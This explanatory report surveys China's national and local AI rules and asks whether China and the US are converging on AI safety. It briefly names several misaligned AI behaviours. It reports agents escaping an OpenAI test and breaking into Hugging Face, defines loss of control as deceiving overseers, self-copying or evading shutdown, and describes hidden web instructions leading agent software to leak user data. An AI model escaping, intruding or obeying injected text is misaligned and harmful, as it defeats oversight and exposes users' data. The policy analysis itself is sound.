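# China's National and Local AI Governance, and Whether the Major Powers Are Converging on AI Safety

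## What is the claim that the major powers are converging on AI safety?

China and the United States build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat AI as central to their rivalry. Since 2023, officials in China, the United States and Europe have warned that the most capable systems could do serious harm across borders. Analysts disagree about whether those warnings amount to a shared position.

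Concordia AI, a research and advisory group in Beijing, made an early claim of convergence on 14 May 2024. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) wrote that three Chinese decisions pointed to "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers" compared with early 2023. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks from a British summit in November 2023. It had also issued a joint statement on AI governance with France and agreed to open a government dialogue on AI with the United States.

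All three are diplomatic acts, and the third had produced nothing yet because the two delegations first met on the day the report came out. Elsewhere in the report, Zhou, Ng and Tse were much less optimistic. They saw no apparent focus on frontier AI safety among China's top leaders. Beijing had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in six months, and three Chinese developers that had described their safety work gave no sign of testing for the most serious risks. The 2024 claim was therefore about views and their direction, not that China regulates advanced AI as other powers do.

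Jack Clark, a co-founder of the US developer Anthropic, later made a stronger version of the claim, writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Alex Colville of the China Media Project quoted that line in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) while arguing against what he called an "imagined convergence". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took a position between the two. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he found mounting evidence that Chinese scientists and officials shared the concern about extreme risks, but he gave little weight to China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration alone. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making, so they had reason to sign whatever they thought of the risks.

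Concordia AI has some incentive to notice agreement, because it is a social enterprise that promotes international cooperation. It also advises on policy, runs safety forums and holds an expert post in China's AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. In the 2024 report it declared that no government or political group funds it, and it disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Writers at the China Media Project count it among the "well-connected groups" that amplify Beijing's promises. Concordia AI also reads Chinese documents that few outsiders open, and its descriptions of them deserve more trust than its judgement of their significance.

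### Frontier AI, CBRN misuse and loss of control

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves. Zhou, Ng and Tse gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples, which have since been far surpassed. They also included narrow systems in dangerous fields, such as models for bioengineering, which a definition based on general capability leaves out.

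Two dangers recur in the official texts: CBRN misuse and loss of control. CBRN misuse is the use of AI to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model gives someone who intends harm the knowledge or troubleshooting they lack. In loss of control, the AI system itself acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily correct or stop. A developer can limit misuse by filtering training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests and restricting access, whereas loss of control calls for tests of whether a model deceives its overseers, copies itself or evades shutdown. A government may take one danger seriously and hardly think about the other, so a general expression of concern about frontier risk is weak evidence of convergence.

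### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Zhou, Ng and Tse use "safety" to mean protection against broad harm from AI through accident or misuse, and "security" to mean protection of AI systems against attack. *Anquan* can also refer to the security of the state. Decoding China, a glossary of Chinese political terms, treats "national security" and "state security" as translations of a single Chinese term, whose core meaning is the defence of the Communist Party's rule.

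A Party decision of July 2024 shows why *anquan* is hard to interpret. At the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years, the leadership called for new institutions for AI *anquan*. The Party's official English version has "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system," implies a somewhat larger commitment. Neither translation makes clear which sense of *anquan* the leaders meant, so Sheehan relied on where the clause appears. It comes directly after cybersecurity in a passage on public security that also covers food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the leaders addressed AI-generated content in a separate section. He concluded that they had large-scale threats to the public in mind. His inference is sensible but uncertain, because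 an official explainer published with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, but not extreme risks.

A 2025 national standard uses the same word, *anquan*, differently. Colville reports that the drafters listed 31 main *anquan* risks and put violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. English readers who are correctly told that China tests public chatbots for "AI safety" may well imagine different tests.

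Translators have no settled way to choose between "safety" and "security." *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), a DigiChina translation, uses "security" in its title, but its discussion of the concept starts with Asimov's laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for the newsletter ChinAI, uses "safety/security" for a government think tank's report that covers problems ranging from jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, to failures of value alignment. The double form is clumsy, but it shows that the term is ambiguous, and readers can then judge its meaning from what the surrounding text covers and which body wrote it.

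### Who makes AI policy in China

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* stresses that political power lies with the Party even where a state body signs the document. Party commissions give direction. Xi Jinping's chief of staff, Cai Qi, now heads the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi used to chair, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang heads the Central Science and Technology Commission. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the big development plans, including the AI plan of 2017 and the "AI+" initiative of 2025. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, passes laws. The government announced a comprehensive AI law in June 2023, but in October 2026 Concordia AI was still covering drafts by outside experts.

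Ministries and agencies write nearly all the rules that companies face. The lead agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. It also serves as the office of the cyberspace commission. Asia Society analysts point out in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. This overlap helps explain why the CAC's early rules dealt with what people could read online. Sheehan sees a wider range of interests over the past two years or so, including psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

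The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's regulations, and supplies technical work through institutes such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has coordinated AI policy across ministries since shortly after ChatGPT's release. No public document describes this role, and Sheehan could not establish how well the coordination works. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds major projects and advises the leadership on where the science is heading.

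Much of the detail comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. In 2026 it had a new working group on AI *anquan*, chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the vice-chairs came from the national cyber-emergency centre, a research institute of the police ministry, a state centre that evaluates information security, and CAICT. Between them, these institutions work on most of the things *anquan* can refer to.

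Provinces and cities add their own regulations, subsidies and trial schemes, mainly to speed development, judging by the 2024 report. No single body in China both specialises in evaluating frontier models and has authority over them. The Asia Society's analysts describe a similar gap in Washington, where the agency with the most testing expertise cannot control a model's release.

### Which instruments bind

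*AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) arranges Chinese AI policy in layers, roughly from the strongest instruments to the weakest, starting with binding regulation. China's Legislation Law sets the order of the top layers, and its Standardization Law separates compulsory standards from voluntary ones.

| Instrument | Issuer | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binds the whole country | Cybersecurity Law |
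| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binds the whole country, below laws | Network data security regulations (2024) |
| Departmental measure | CAC, MIIT and other ministries | Binds the whole country, below the two above | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) |
| Local regulation | Provincial or city people's congress | Binds within the territory, below laws and administrative regulations | Shenzhen's AI industry regulations (2022) |
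| Mandatory standard | National standards authorities | Compulsory technical requirements | Labelling of AI-generated content (2025) |
| Recommended standard | National standards authorities, with committees such as TC260 | Voluntary, unless a binding rule or a regulator relies on it | Basic security requirements for generative AI (2025) |
| Framework | TC260 and similar bodies | Guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework |
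| Plan | State Council or ministries | Directs officials; creates no duties for companies by itself | "AI+" initiative (2025) |
| Local policy | Provincial and city governments | Targets, funding and instructions to local offices | Beijing's measures on general-purpose AI (2023) |

The ranking is not absolute. If a local regulation and a departmental measure conflict, neither automatically takes precedence. The State Council can decide that the local regulation applies, but if it favors the departmental measure, it must refer the matter to the NPC Standing Committee. A recommended standard is formally voluntary but can be close to mandatory in practice. For example, a company that wants to launch a public chatbot must first register it with the CAC, which judges the application by the standard.

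A text without legal force can still be important. Geopolitechs reports in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding law since its generative AI rules and keeps its influence through TC260's framework updates. Foreign readers risk mistaking a framework's sentence about loss of control for a current legal duty, when it may instead indicate a future one.

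### Five meanings of convergence

People who argue about convergence often mean different things by it, and evidence for one kind of convergence may not be evidence for another.

In the least demanding sense, convergence means that governments use the same words. Joint declarations would show this, as would matching language in documents that each government writes for its own officials. The domestic documents are better evidence because governments have less reason to please foreigners in them. In 2021, for example, two years before the Bletchley summit, an expert committee under China's science ministry called for AI to stay under human control. Evidence against this kind of convergence would include Chinese and English versions of a text that list different dangers, or officials who discuss extreme risk abroad but not at home.

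Governments can also agree on a list of risks but rank them differently. The evidence for a shared ranking would be which risks each government puts first and assigns staff and money to, not just which ones it mentions. Late in 2025, AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted the risk of losing control of highly general AI but rated it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. The US has its own ranking. The Asia Society's analysts describe its June 2026 executive order as concerned mainly with cyber capabilities. If each government gave most of its effort to a danger the other treated as secondary, that would count against convergence on priorities, however similar their lists.

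A third possible kind of convergence is that the major powers impose similar duties on AI developers at home. Judging this means comparing what developers must do before and after release, who checks, and what happens to a company that refuses. Matching obligations to test for dangerous capabilities and report incidents would be evidence of convergence. Evidence against it would include a duty that is compulsory on one side and optional on the other, or a shared term that means different things. For example, "red-teaming", the practice of probing a model for bad behaviour, may mean checking whether it helps with pathogens in one country and whether it expresses forbidden opinions in another. This kind of convergence needs no agreement between governments. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls it "AI safety in parallel", with each country reducing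 risks for the sake of its own security whatever the other does.

Statements and even rules can require little sacrifice, so a fourth sense of convergence is restraint that means giving something up. A developer might delay a profitable release, keep a model's weights private or stop a training run, or a government might order it to. An actor who did not believe in the danger would have little reason to accept such losses. Motives still need checking, since a company may withhold a model to protect its revenue and a state may do so to deny it to rivals. Restraint that ends as soon as a competitor gains ground would be evidence against convergence. The pressure to abandon restraint is strong in China, where policy advisers like to repeat the Party maxim that "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," and no weaker in an American industry that fears losing its lead.

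The most demanding sense of convergence is a joint commitment that each side can check. That would take a text with defined thresholds, an obligation to act when a model crosses them, and some means of detecting a breach, such as shared test methods, mandatory reports or inspection. A hotline or a regular meeting is useful but falls short because it doesn't commit either side to limits that it could breach. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now and treats them as a bonus. The Asia Society's analysts add that even if both leaders wanted a deal, each country would need an institution that can evaluate a frontier model, determine when it has crossed a threshold, and speak for its government.

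## What do China's national rules require of AI developers?

China has no general AI law and instead regulates developers through narrower rules, which began with recommendation feeds in 2022 and expanded to emotional companion chatbots in July 2026. Nearly all the duties begin when a company offers a service to the public, so most do not apply to a model used only inside the company that trained it.

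The table covers the binding rules in force in December 2026. Most of them set few penalties of their own and rely on "other laws", mainly those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

| Rule and start date | Issuers | Scope | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, 1 March 2022 | CAC, MIIT, police ministry, market regulator | Feeds, rankings, search filters, dispatch systems | File influential algorithms; let users switch off personalisation | Warning, suspension, fine of RMB 10,000–100,000 |
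| Synthetic media, 10 January 2023 | CAC, MIIT, police ministry | Generated text, voices, music, images and virtual people | File influential algorithms; label content; verify users' identity | Other laws |
| Generative AI, 15 August 2023 | CAC and six other agencies | Generative services for the mainland public | Assess and register influential services; control data and outputs | Other laws; otherwise warning, correction order or suspension |
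| Labelling, 1 September 2025 | CAC, MIIT, police ministry, broadcasting regulator | AI-generated content online | Add visible and hidden labels | Other laws |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 1 January 2026 | NPC Standing Committee | State policy on AI | None for developers in the AI article | None for the AI article |
| AI ethics review, 2 April 2026 | MIIT and nine other bodies | Research and development with ethical risks | Put projects before an ethics committee | Other laws |
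| Companion services, 15 July 2026 | CAC, economic planning agency, MIIT, police ministry, market regulator | Continuing emotional interaction with the public | Assess safety; intervene in crises; protect minors | Other laws; otherwise suspension and fines of up to RMB 200,000 |

### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

The recommendation rules cover consumer protection as well as politics. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, lists the main duties. A platform may not use what it knows about a customer's habits to charge that customer an unreasonable price. It must let users turn off personalised recommendations, explain roughly how the system works, and give children a mode with limits on content and time.

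Heavier duties apply to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which must go through a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. This phrase predates the AI rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that every AI-specific regulation refers such services to assessment provisions from November 2018, which deal with forums, blogs, chat rooms and public accounts. A service's possible influence on the public therefore triggers China's main AI security assessment, regardless of how capable the underlying model is.

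The synthetic-media rules of 2023 extended algorithm filing to the companies that supply the technology behind a service. The interim measures on generative AI followed seven months later and are still the centre of the system. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the English text from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, make a provider responsible as the producer of the content its model generates. The provider must use lawful training data and take steps against discrimination. When it discovers illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against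 it.

The interim measures set no fines of their own. Where other laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a provider, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service, which would cost the owner of a popular chatbot far more than most fines. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC completed the text, and released several major products after it took effect in August, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. Beijing can evidently delay AI products, even when this does some harm to its own industry. Judging by the measures, though, it was then worried mostly about what chatbots might tell people.

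Since September 2025, providers have also had to give AI-generated content a visible or audible label for the audience and a hidden label in the file's metadata, which helps platforms recognise the content when someone reposts it.

The newest AI provision with the rank of law, an article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, imposes no obligations on developers. It commits the state to support research, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It also gives ministries a firmer basis for future rules. The same amendment raised the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity failures to RMB 10 million, which could matter for AI because the AI rules use the law's penalties.

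### Taking a chatbot through registration

If a company wants to launch its own model in mainland China as a general chatbot, officials will treat the chatbot as a service that can influence public opinion, because anyone will be able to ask it about the news. The company must then submit a security assessment and an algorithm filing. On top of these requirements, the CAC has built a registration procedure for generative AI services. It judges applications against TC260's security standard, which began as a technical document in February 2024 and became a national standard in 2025.

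Lantern starts with the training data. Its staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen samples, and at least 96% must be free of illegal or harmful content. With 4,000 samples, the company fails if more than 160 are bad. Software then screens at least a tenth of the whole dataset using keywords and classifiers, and at least 98% of the screened data must pass.

The company then draws at least 1,000 questions from its question bank, which must cover all 31 of the standard's risks, and puts them to Lantern. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Lantern must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of another set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model that refuses every question about politics would also fail.

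The company may run the tests itself or hire an outside tester. It sends the results to the CAC's office in its province, along with its question sets, blocked keywords, user agreement and rules for tagging data. The provincial office runs its own checks before the central CAC decides. If Lantern passes, it receives a filing number, which the company must display with the model's name. Another company that builds a travel planner on Lantern through a programming interface needs only a lighter registration with local regulators.

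None of the pass marks measures a dangerous capability. The 2024 document told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but TC260 attached no test to that instruction. Lantern could complete every step without anyone finding out how much it would help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

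By the end of 2025, 748 services had been through the process, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC added 48 in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert recorded another 72 for March and April. That brought the total to 868 by the end of April, plus 530 applications with the lighter registration. At that four-month pace, the number of services would pass 1,000 in autumn 2026.

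### Ethics review before launch

The ethics review measures apply earlier than registration because they cover research and development, even if no public service results. They apply to AI work that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Every company, university or institute doing AI research and development must set up an ethics committee. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but MIIT and its partners removed that phrase from the final text, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

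The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) gives the clearest account of the procedure. A project's leader submits the research plan, data sources, algorithms, testing methods and expected uses, together with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Under the general procedure, at least five committee members meet, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. It can approve the project, reject it or send it back to be modified and reviewed again. The translation calls the last outcome "approval after modification", but the Chinese text on the website of the Institute of Physics, CAS, has 修改后再审 ("review again after modification"). Committees normally check on approved projects at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

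Some of the review criteria relate to loss of control. Committees must ask whether a system stays robust in open environments and extreme situations, whether users can control and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. The other criteria cover human well-being, fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy.

Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts, with follow-up every six months: human-machine systems with a strong effect on behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. Lantern would fall into the second group. Its developer could still skip the expert review, because Article 26 waives it where registration already requires ethical compliance. A similar model kept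 inside the company would have no such registration, so on a literal reading it would face the stricter ethics procedure.

It is hard to say how strict that will be. The first reviewer is the developer's own committee, and the measures set no capability level at which a project must stop. Officials also seem to have other harms in mind. MIIT's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the ministry's explanation of the measures, gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of growing risks. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) mentions discrimination and emotional dependence. The pilot began in May in provincial-level regions that host national AI pilot zones. CAICT and another state standards institute plan detailed standards on risk assessment and review procedures, and those will probably determine whether committees ask about deception or weapons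 at all.

### Emotional companion services

Adding a virtual girlfriend to Lantern would require another safety assessment. The companion rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. They don't cover customer service bots, work assistants or educational tools. The rules are China's first on AI companions, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

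Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the duties of providers. They may not encourage self-harm, manipulate users emotionally or set out to make them dependent. If a user shows signs of dependence, the service must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems to be at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need parental consent for other companion services. Providers also need a user's separate consent to train on sensitive personal details from conversations, unless another law provides otherwise.

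Providers must report a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores have to check that the provider has completed the assessment before they list an app. In the final version, regulators narrowed the scope of the December 2025 draft and removed its requirement that a human take over the conversation in high-risk situations. AI Safety in China describes the final version as easier for industry but stricter on child protection.

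Fines under China's interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services are small. The maximum, RMB 200,000 (about US$30,000), applies only where a breach endangers life and health and causes harm. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation, records the rules as Order No. 21 of the CAC and four other bodies, which makes them a departmental measure. The issuing bodies had little room to set higher fines, because a 2021 State Council notice caps fines in such measures at RMB 100,000 in general and RMB 200,000 where life, health or financial security has been harmed. Bigger penalties for AI developers would have to come from a law or a State Council regulation.

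*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CAC has also published draft rules of this type on digital humans, the animated figures that present a service to its users.

### AI agents and "operational loss of control"

AI agents became a regulatory problem in early 2026, when the agent software OpenClaw spread quickly in China. MIIT's vulnerability database published a warning about certain versions on 5 February. In March the national cyber-emergency centre described how hidden instructions on a web page could make the software leak its user's data, and the Ministry of State Security published advice titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". According to AI Safety in China, the episode brought agent safety into mainstream policy.

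In May the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT jointly issued a policy on AI agents that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to The Standard, developers are to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say. The policy also covers data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities.

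The word "operational" probably narrows the idea. An agent that deletes the wrong files or sends confidential data to a stranger is out of control in operation, but it doesn't threaten humanity. TC260's 90-page report on agents, from the same spring, similarly maps 11 threats but concentrates on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for human intervention, which would help against more serious loss of control too.

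The May policy is better described as a policy framework, Morrison Foerster's term, than as "rules" that "require" things of developers, as the Reuters report puts it. Morrison Foerster does, however, list it among national laws and regulations. Like a plan, it will mostly affect companies once regulators write its points into measures and standards, or ask about them during an inspection. TC260's practice guide on deploying agents has even less force, since documents in that series only offer guidance.

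China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. No company has to comply until the authorities issue the standard and it takes effect. The text is not yet public, so it is unclear whether it will include a test for agents that resist being stopped, or only tests for leaks and unauthorised access. A TC260 paper had separately proposed eight agent standards, six of them for the next year or two, on subjects such as security testing and collaboration between several agents.

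### Content, social order and frontier risk

Most of the duties in force concern content and social order, including the ban on subversive material, the assessment of services that can sway opinion, the labels and the question banks. Others protect users from unfair prices, discrimination, addiction or manipulation. Only the controllability questions in the ethics review and the May policy on agents come close to addressing frontier risk. So far, companies conduct that review themselves, and the policy is only a statement of what the government wants.

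China's content rules overlap somewhat with frontier safety. The 2023 measures forbid content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, so a provider that filters out weapons instructions satisfies a content rule and reduces CBRN misuse. But content rules apply to individual answers. Frontier evaluations test what a model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards, or what it would do by itself with access to tools, and no binding national rule requires developers to run them.

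The widest gap in the rules concerns models used only inside a company. Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts organisations that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This exemption is sensible for ordinary research, but a highly capable model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026, agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A Chinese company running the same kind of test would not have to register the model with the CAC first. The ethics measures might apply, but mainly through the company's own committee.

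The rules also set no capability threshold at which a developer must stop or tell the government. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, has said that frontier regulation in China does not require regular red-teaming. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) summarises her account, in which regulation depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Zhang is close to the drafting debates, and her candid description fits the texts of the rules.

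### The unfinished AI law

A general AI law could fill these gaps. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023 and kept it in its 2024 legislative plan, but in 2025 replaced it with a general line about legislation for the healthy development of AI. The NPC's plans have also become vaguer. AI Safety in China takes this to mean that a comprehensive law is still under consideration but not urgent.

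Scholars have written their own drafts in the meantime. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) produced the first in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The CUPL group followed in 2024. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* highlights two provisions on frontier AI from the expert drafts that existed when it was written: special oversight of foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other systems, and a requirement to align artificial general intelligence with human values.

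Both groups went further in early 2026. The CASS scholars outlined a new version of their draft that would require developers of foundation models to manage extreme risks throughout a model's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It covers catastrophes that begin with a technical loss of control or cascading failures, and it extends the duties to agents. In its article, a less detailed list of research topics, the CUPL group also called for frontier safety standards, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. The two proposals are not entirely independent evidence of concern, because many of CUPL's guest experts had also worked on the CASS draft, according to AI Safety in China.

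In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University took a different approach with a "basic law" of only 13 pages, which leaves the details to later regulations. It sorts AI mainly by use, listing banned purposes, such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and high-risk fields, such as health care, courts and critical infrastructure. Capabilities such as mass dissemination, automated decision-making and social mobilisation also make a system high-risk if they could cause systemic harm. It offers developers less guidance on the risks of bioweapons and self-replication than the CASS outline does.

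Zhou Hui, who led a CASS draft, argues that after a general law has passed, the State Council should receive explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies in extreme cases, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. More broadly, he complains that the present rules are fragmented, weakly enforced and unclear about who is in charge.

Two articles in state media in April 2026 opposed unified legislation, arguing that "conditions are not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. The companion rules give this argument some support, because regulators took them from public draft to legal force in about seven months, and a statute would almost certainly have taken longer. But speed is less of an advantage where ministries lack the power they need. A ministry that can fine a company only US$30,000 can do little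 to pressure a frontier developer except threaten to suspend its public service, and that threat has no force if the model is not yet public.

The two articles appeared in state media, which does not make them government policy, but they are consistent with the retreat in the legislative plans. Zhou concedes that China's legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now. In late 2026 the only public drafts were still the scholars', and the government had not announced a date for its own.

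## What do China's provinces and cities do about AI?

China has no national AI law, but Shenzhen and Shanghai have had their own AI regulations since 2022. Both are meant to promote the AI industry. Most of their articles deal with computing power, data, land, finance, talent and places to try out new products. Each has one chapter on governance near the end, which contains 10 of the 73 articles in Shenzhen's regulation and 7 of the 72 in Shanghai's. The two city congresses adopted the regulations shortly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and neither mentions large models.

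### Risk tiers and an ethics committee in Shenzhen

Shenzhen, a special economic zone, acted on a national plan of October 2020 that required it to go first in exploring fields such as AI, self-driving cars and biotechnology. In its official explanation, the city calls the resulting law China's first dedicated legislation for the AI industry. It describes the approach as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation", and the law does contain more promotion than regulation.

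The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) addresses risk mainly in Article 66, which requires city departments to supervise an AI application according to its risk level, the setting in which people use it and the scope of its influence. High-risk applications need an assessment in advance, while low- and medium-risk ones need only advance disclosure and later tracking. But the article does not list high-risk applications, name an assessor or specify what result would keep a product off the market. It leaves the details to separate measures from the city government, without which a company cannot tell which risk tier its product belongs to.

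Article 65 creates a municipal AI ethics committee. The committee drafts ethical and safety norms, studies how algorithms affect jobs and people's rights over their information, and publishes guidelines and examples of good practice. It must also assess and supervise how AI companies in the city follow the norms, so on paper its role is more than advisory. But the city's industry bureau does the committee's daily work, and Article 6 puts the same bureau in charge of developing the AI industry. Officials whose main job is to help local companies grow are badly placed to delay those companies' products.

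The regulation gives companies a few direct duties. Under Article 71, anyone who provides an algorithm for public decisions, or for commercial uses that involve the public interest, must explain it in terms ordinary people can understand. Article 72 requires organisations that develop or apply AI to assess the possible harm to national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights. It also bans products that endanger national security or people's health, discriminate against users or use their habits to overcharge them. The regulation sets no fines of its own and refers to the Civil Code and other national laws. Its penalty clause seems to cover only the bans, so a company could apparently skip the risk assessment without being punished under the regulation.

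Article 44 allows trials of low-risk products for which China has no national or local standard yet, provided they meet advanced international standards and do not involve national security, the public interest or personal safety. Under Article 38, state bodies and public institutions "shall take the lead in using AI products and services", and the city must promote AI in administration and the courts. The regulation's most specific protection for people affected by the resulting decisions is the duty to explain algorithms.

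The city must also promote platforms that test AI's function and reliability, assess its ethical risks, and test its *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security. Translators again disagree on the word. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses "security testing", while *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), a second English version, uses "safety testing". The article doesn't specify what the *anquan* tests involve, so the Chinese text doesn't settle which translation is right.

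### Shanghai's high-risk list and its room for minor violations

Shanghai's congress passed its regulation three weeks after Shenzhen's, but it took effect a month earlier, on 1 October 2022. The governance chapter of Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022) opens with national security, including supply chain security, and requires city departments to inspect how people use AI.

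Article 65 of Shanghai's regulations sets risk tiers similar to Shenzhen's. Shanghai lists high-risk products and services and reviews whether each is necessary, legitimate and controllable. Lower-risk products need disclosure beforehand and controls afterwards, which the article says is meant to promote trial use. Again, the city government has to write the procedures separately.

In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" can mean that a technology stays under human control, or that China does not depend on foreigners for it. Another translation, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022), uses the second meaning in Article 22, which calls for the "independent controllability" of cutting-edge technologies. In a product review, the word more likely refers to human control, though the regulation does not define either meaning.

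Article 65 also allows city departments to draw up, in accordance with the law, a list of minor offences in AI development that bring no administrative penalty. Officials would respond to these with criticism, guidance or a meeting with the company. The regulation exempts no offence, so the effect depends on what departments put on the list. Even so, local inspectors can infer from the article that a small breach need not end in a fine. Shenzhen's regulation has no similar provision.

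Shanghai's ethics body is weaker than Shenzhen's because it has no power to supervise anyone. Its experts take the lead on ethical guidelines, assess potential risks to life, health and public safety, and advise the government and companies. Some of the chapter's other articles set more concrete rules. Employers who use AI in hiring, promotion or discipline may not set discriminatory conditions. Providers of biometric identification need secure technical safeguards and come under the city's cyberspace department. Public services that rely on AI must consider elderly and disabled people and offer them an alternative where needed.

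Article 16, in the earlier chapter on innovation, is the closest to today's model evaluations. It encourages companies and third parties to test algorithm models, and encourages those whose models affect the public interest to send the results to the city. Departments are to "explore" a filing system for tested models. All of this was voluntary, but less than a year later the national rules on generative AI made assessment and filing compulsory for influential services offered to the public.

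Shanghai goes further than Shenzhen on procurement. Government departments, public institutions and state-owned enterprises must take the lead in carrying out AI demonstration projects on a city list, and buy "safe and reliable" AI products. With approval, a government buyer may purchase an innovative product without a public tender even when the price would normally require one.

### Local policies on general-purpose AI

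The next round of local policy responded to large models. Beijing's government issued its measures on general-purpose AI on 23 May 2023, according to China Justice Observer. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* treats them as implementing a shift in national policy, because they came within weeks of a Politburo announcement on general AI. The measures' first priority was to address a shortage of advanced computing power.

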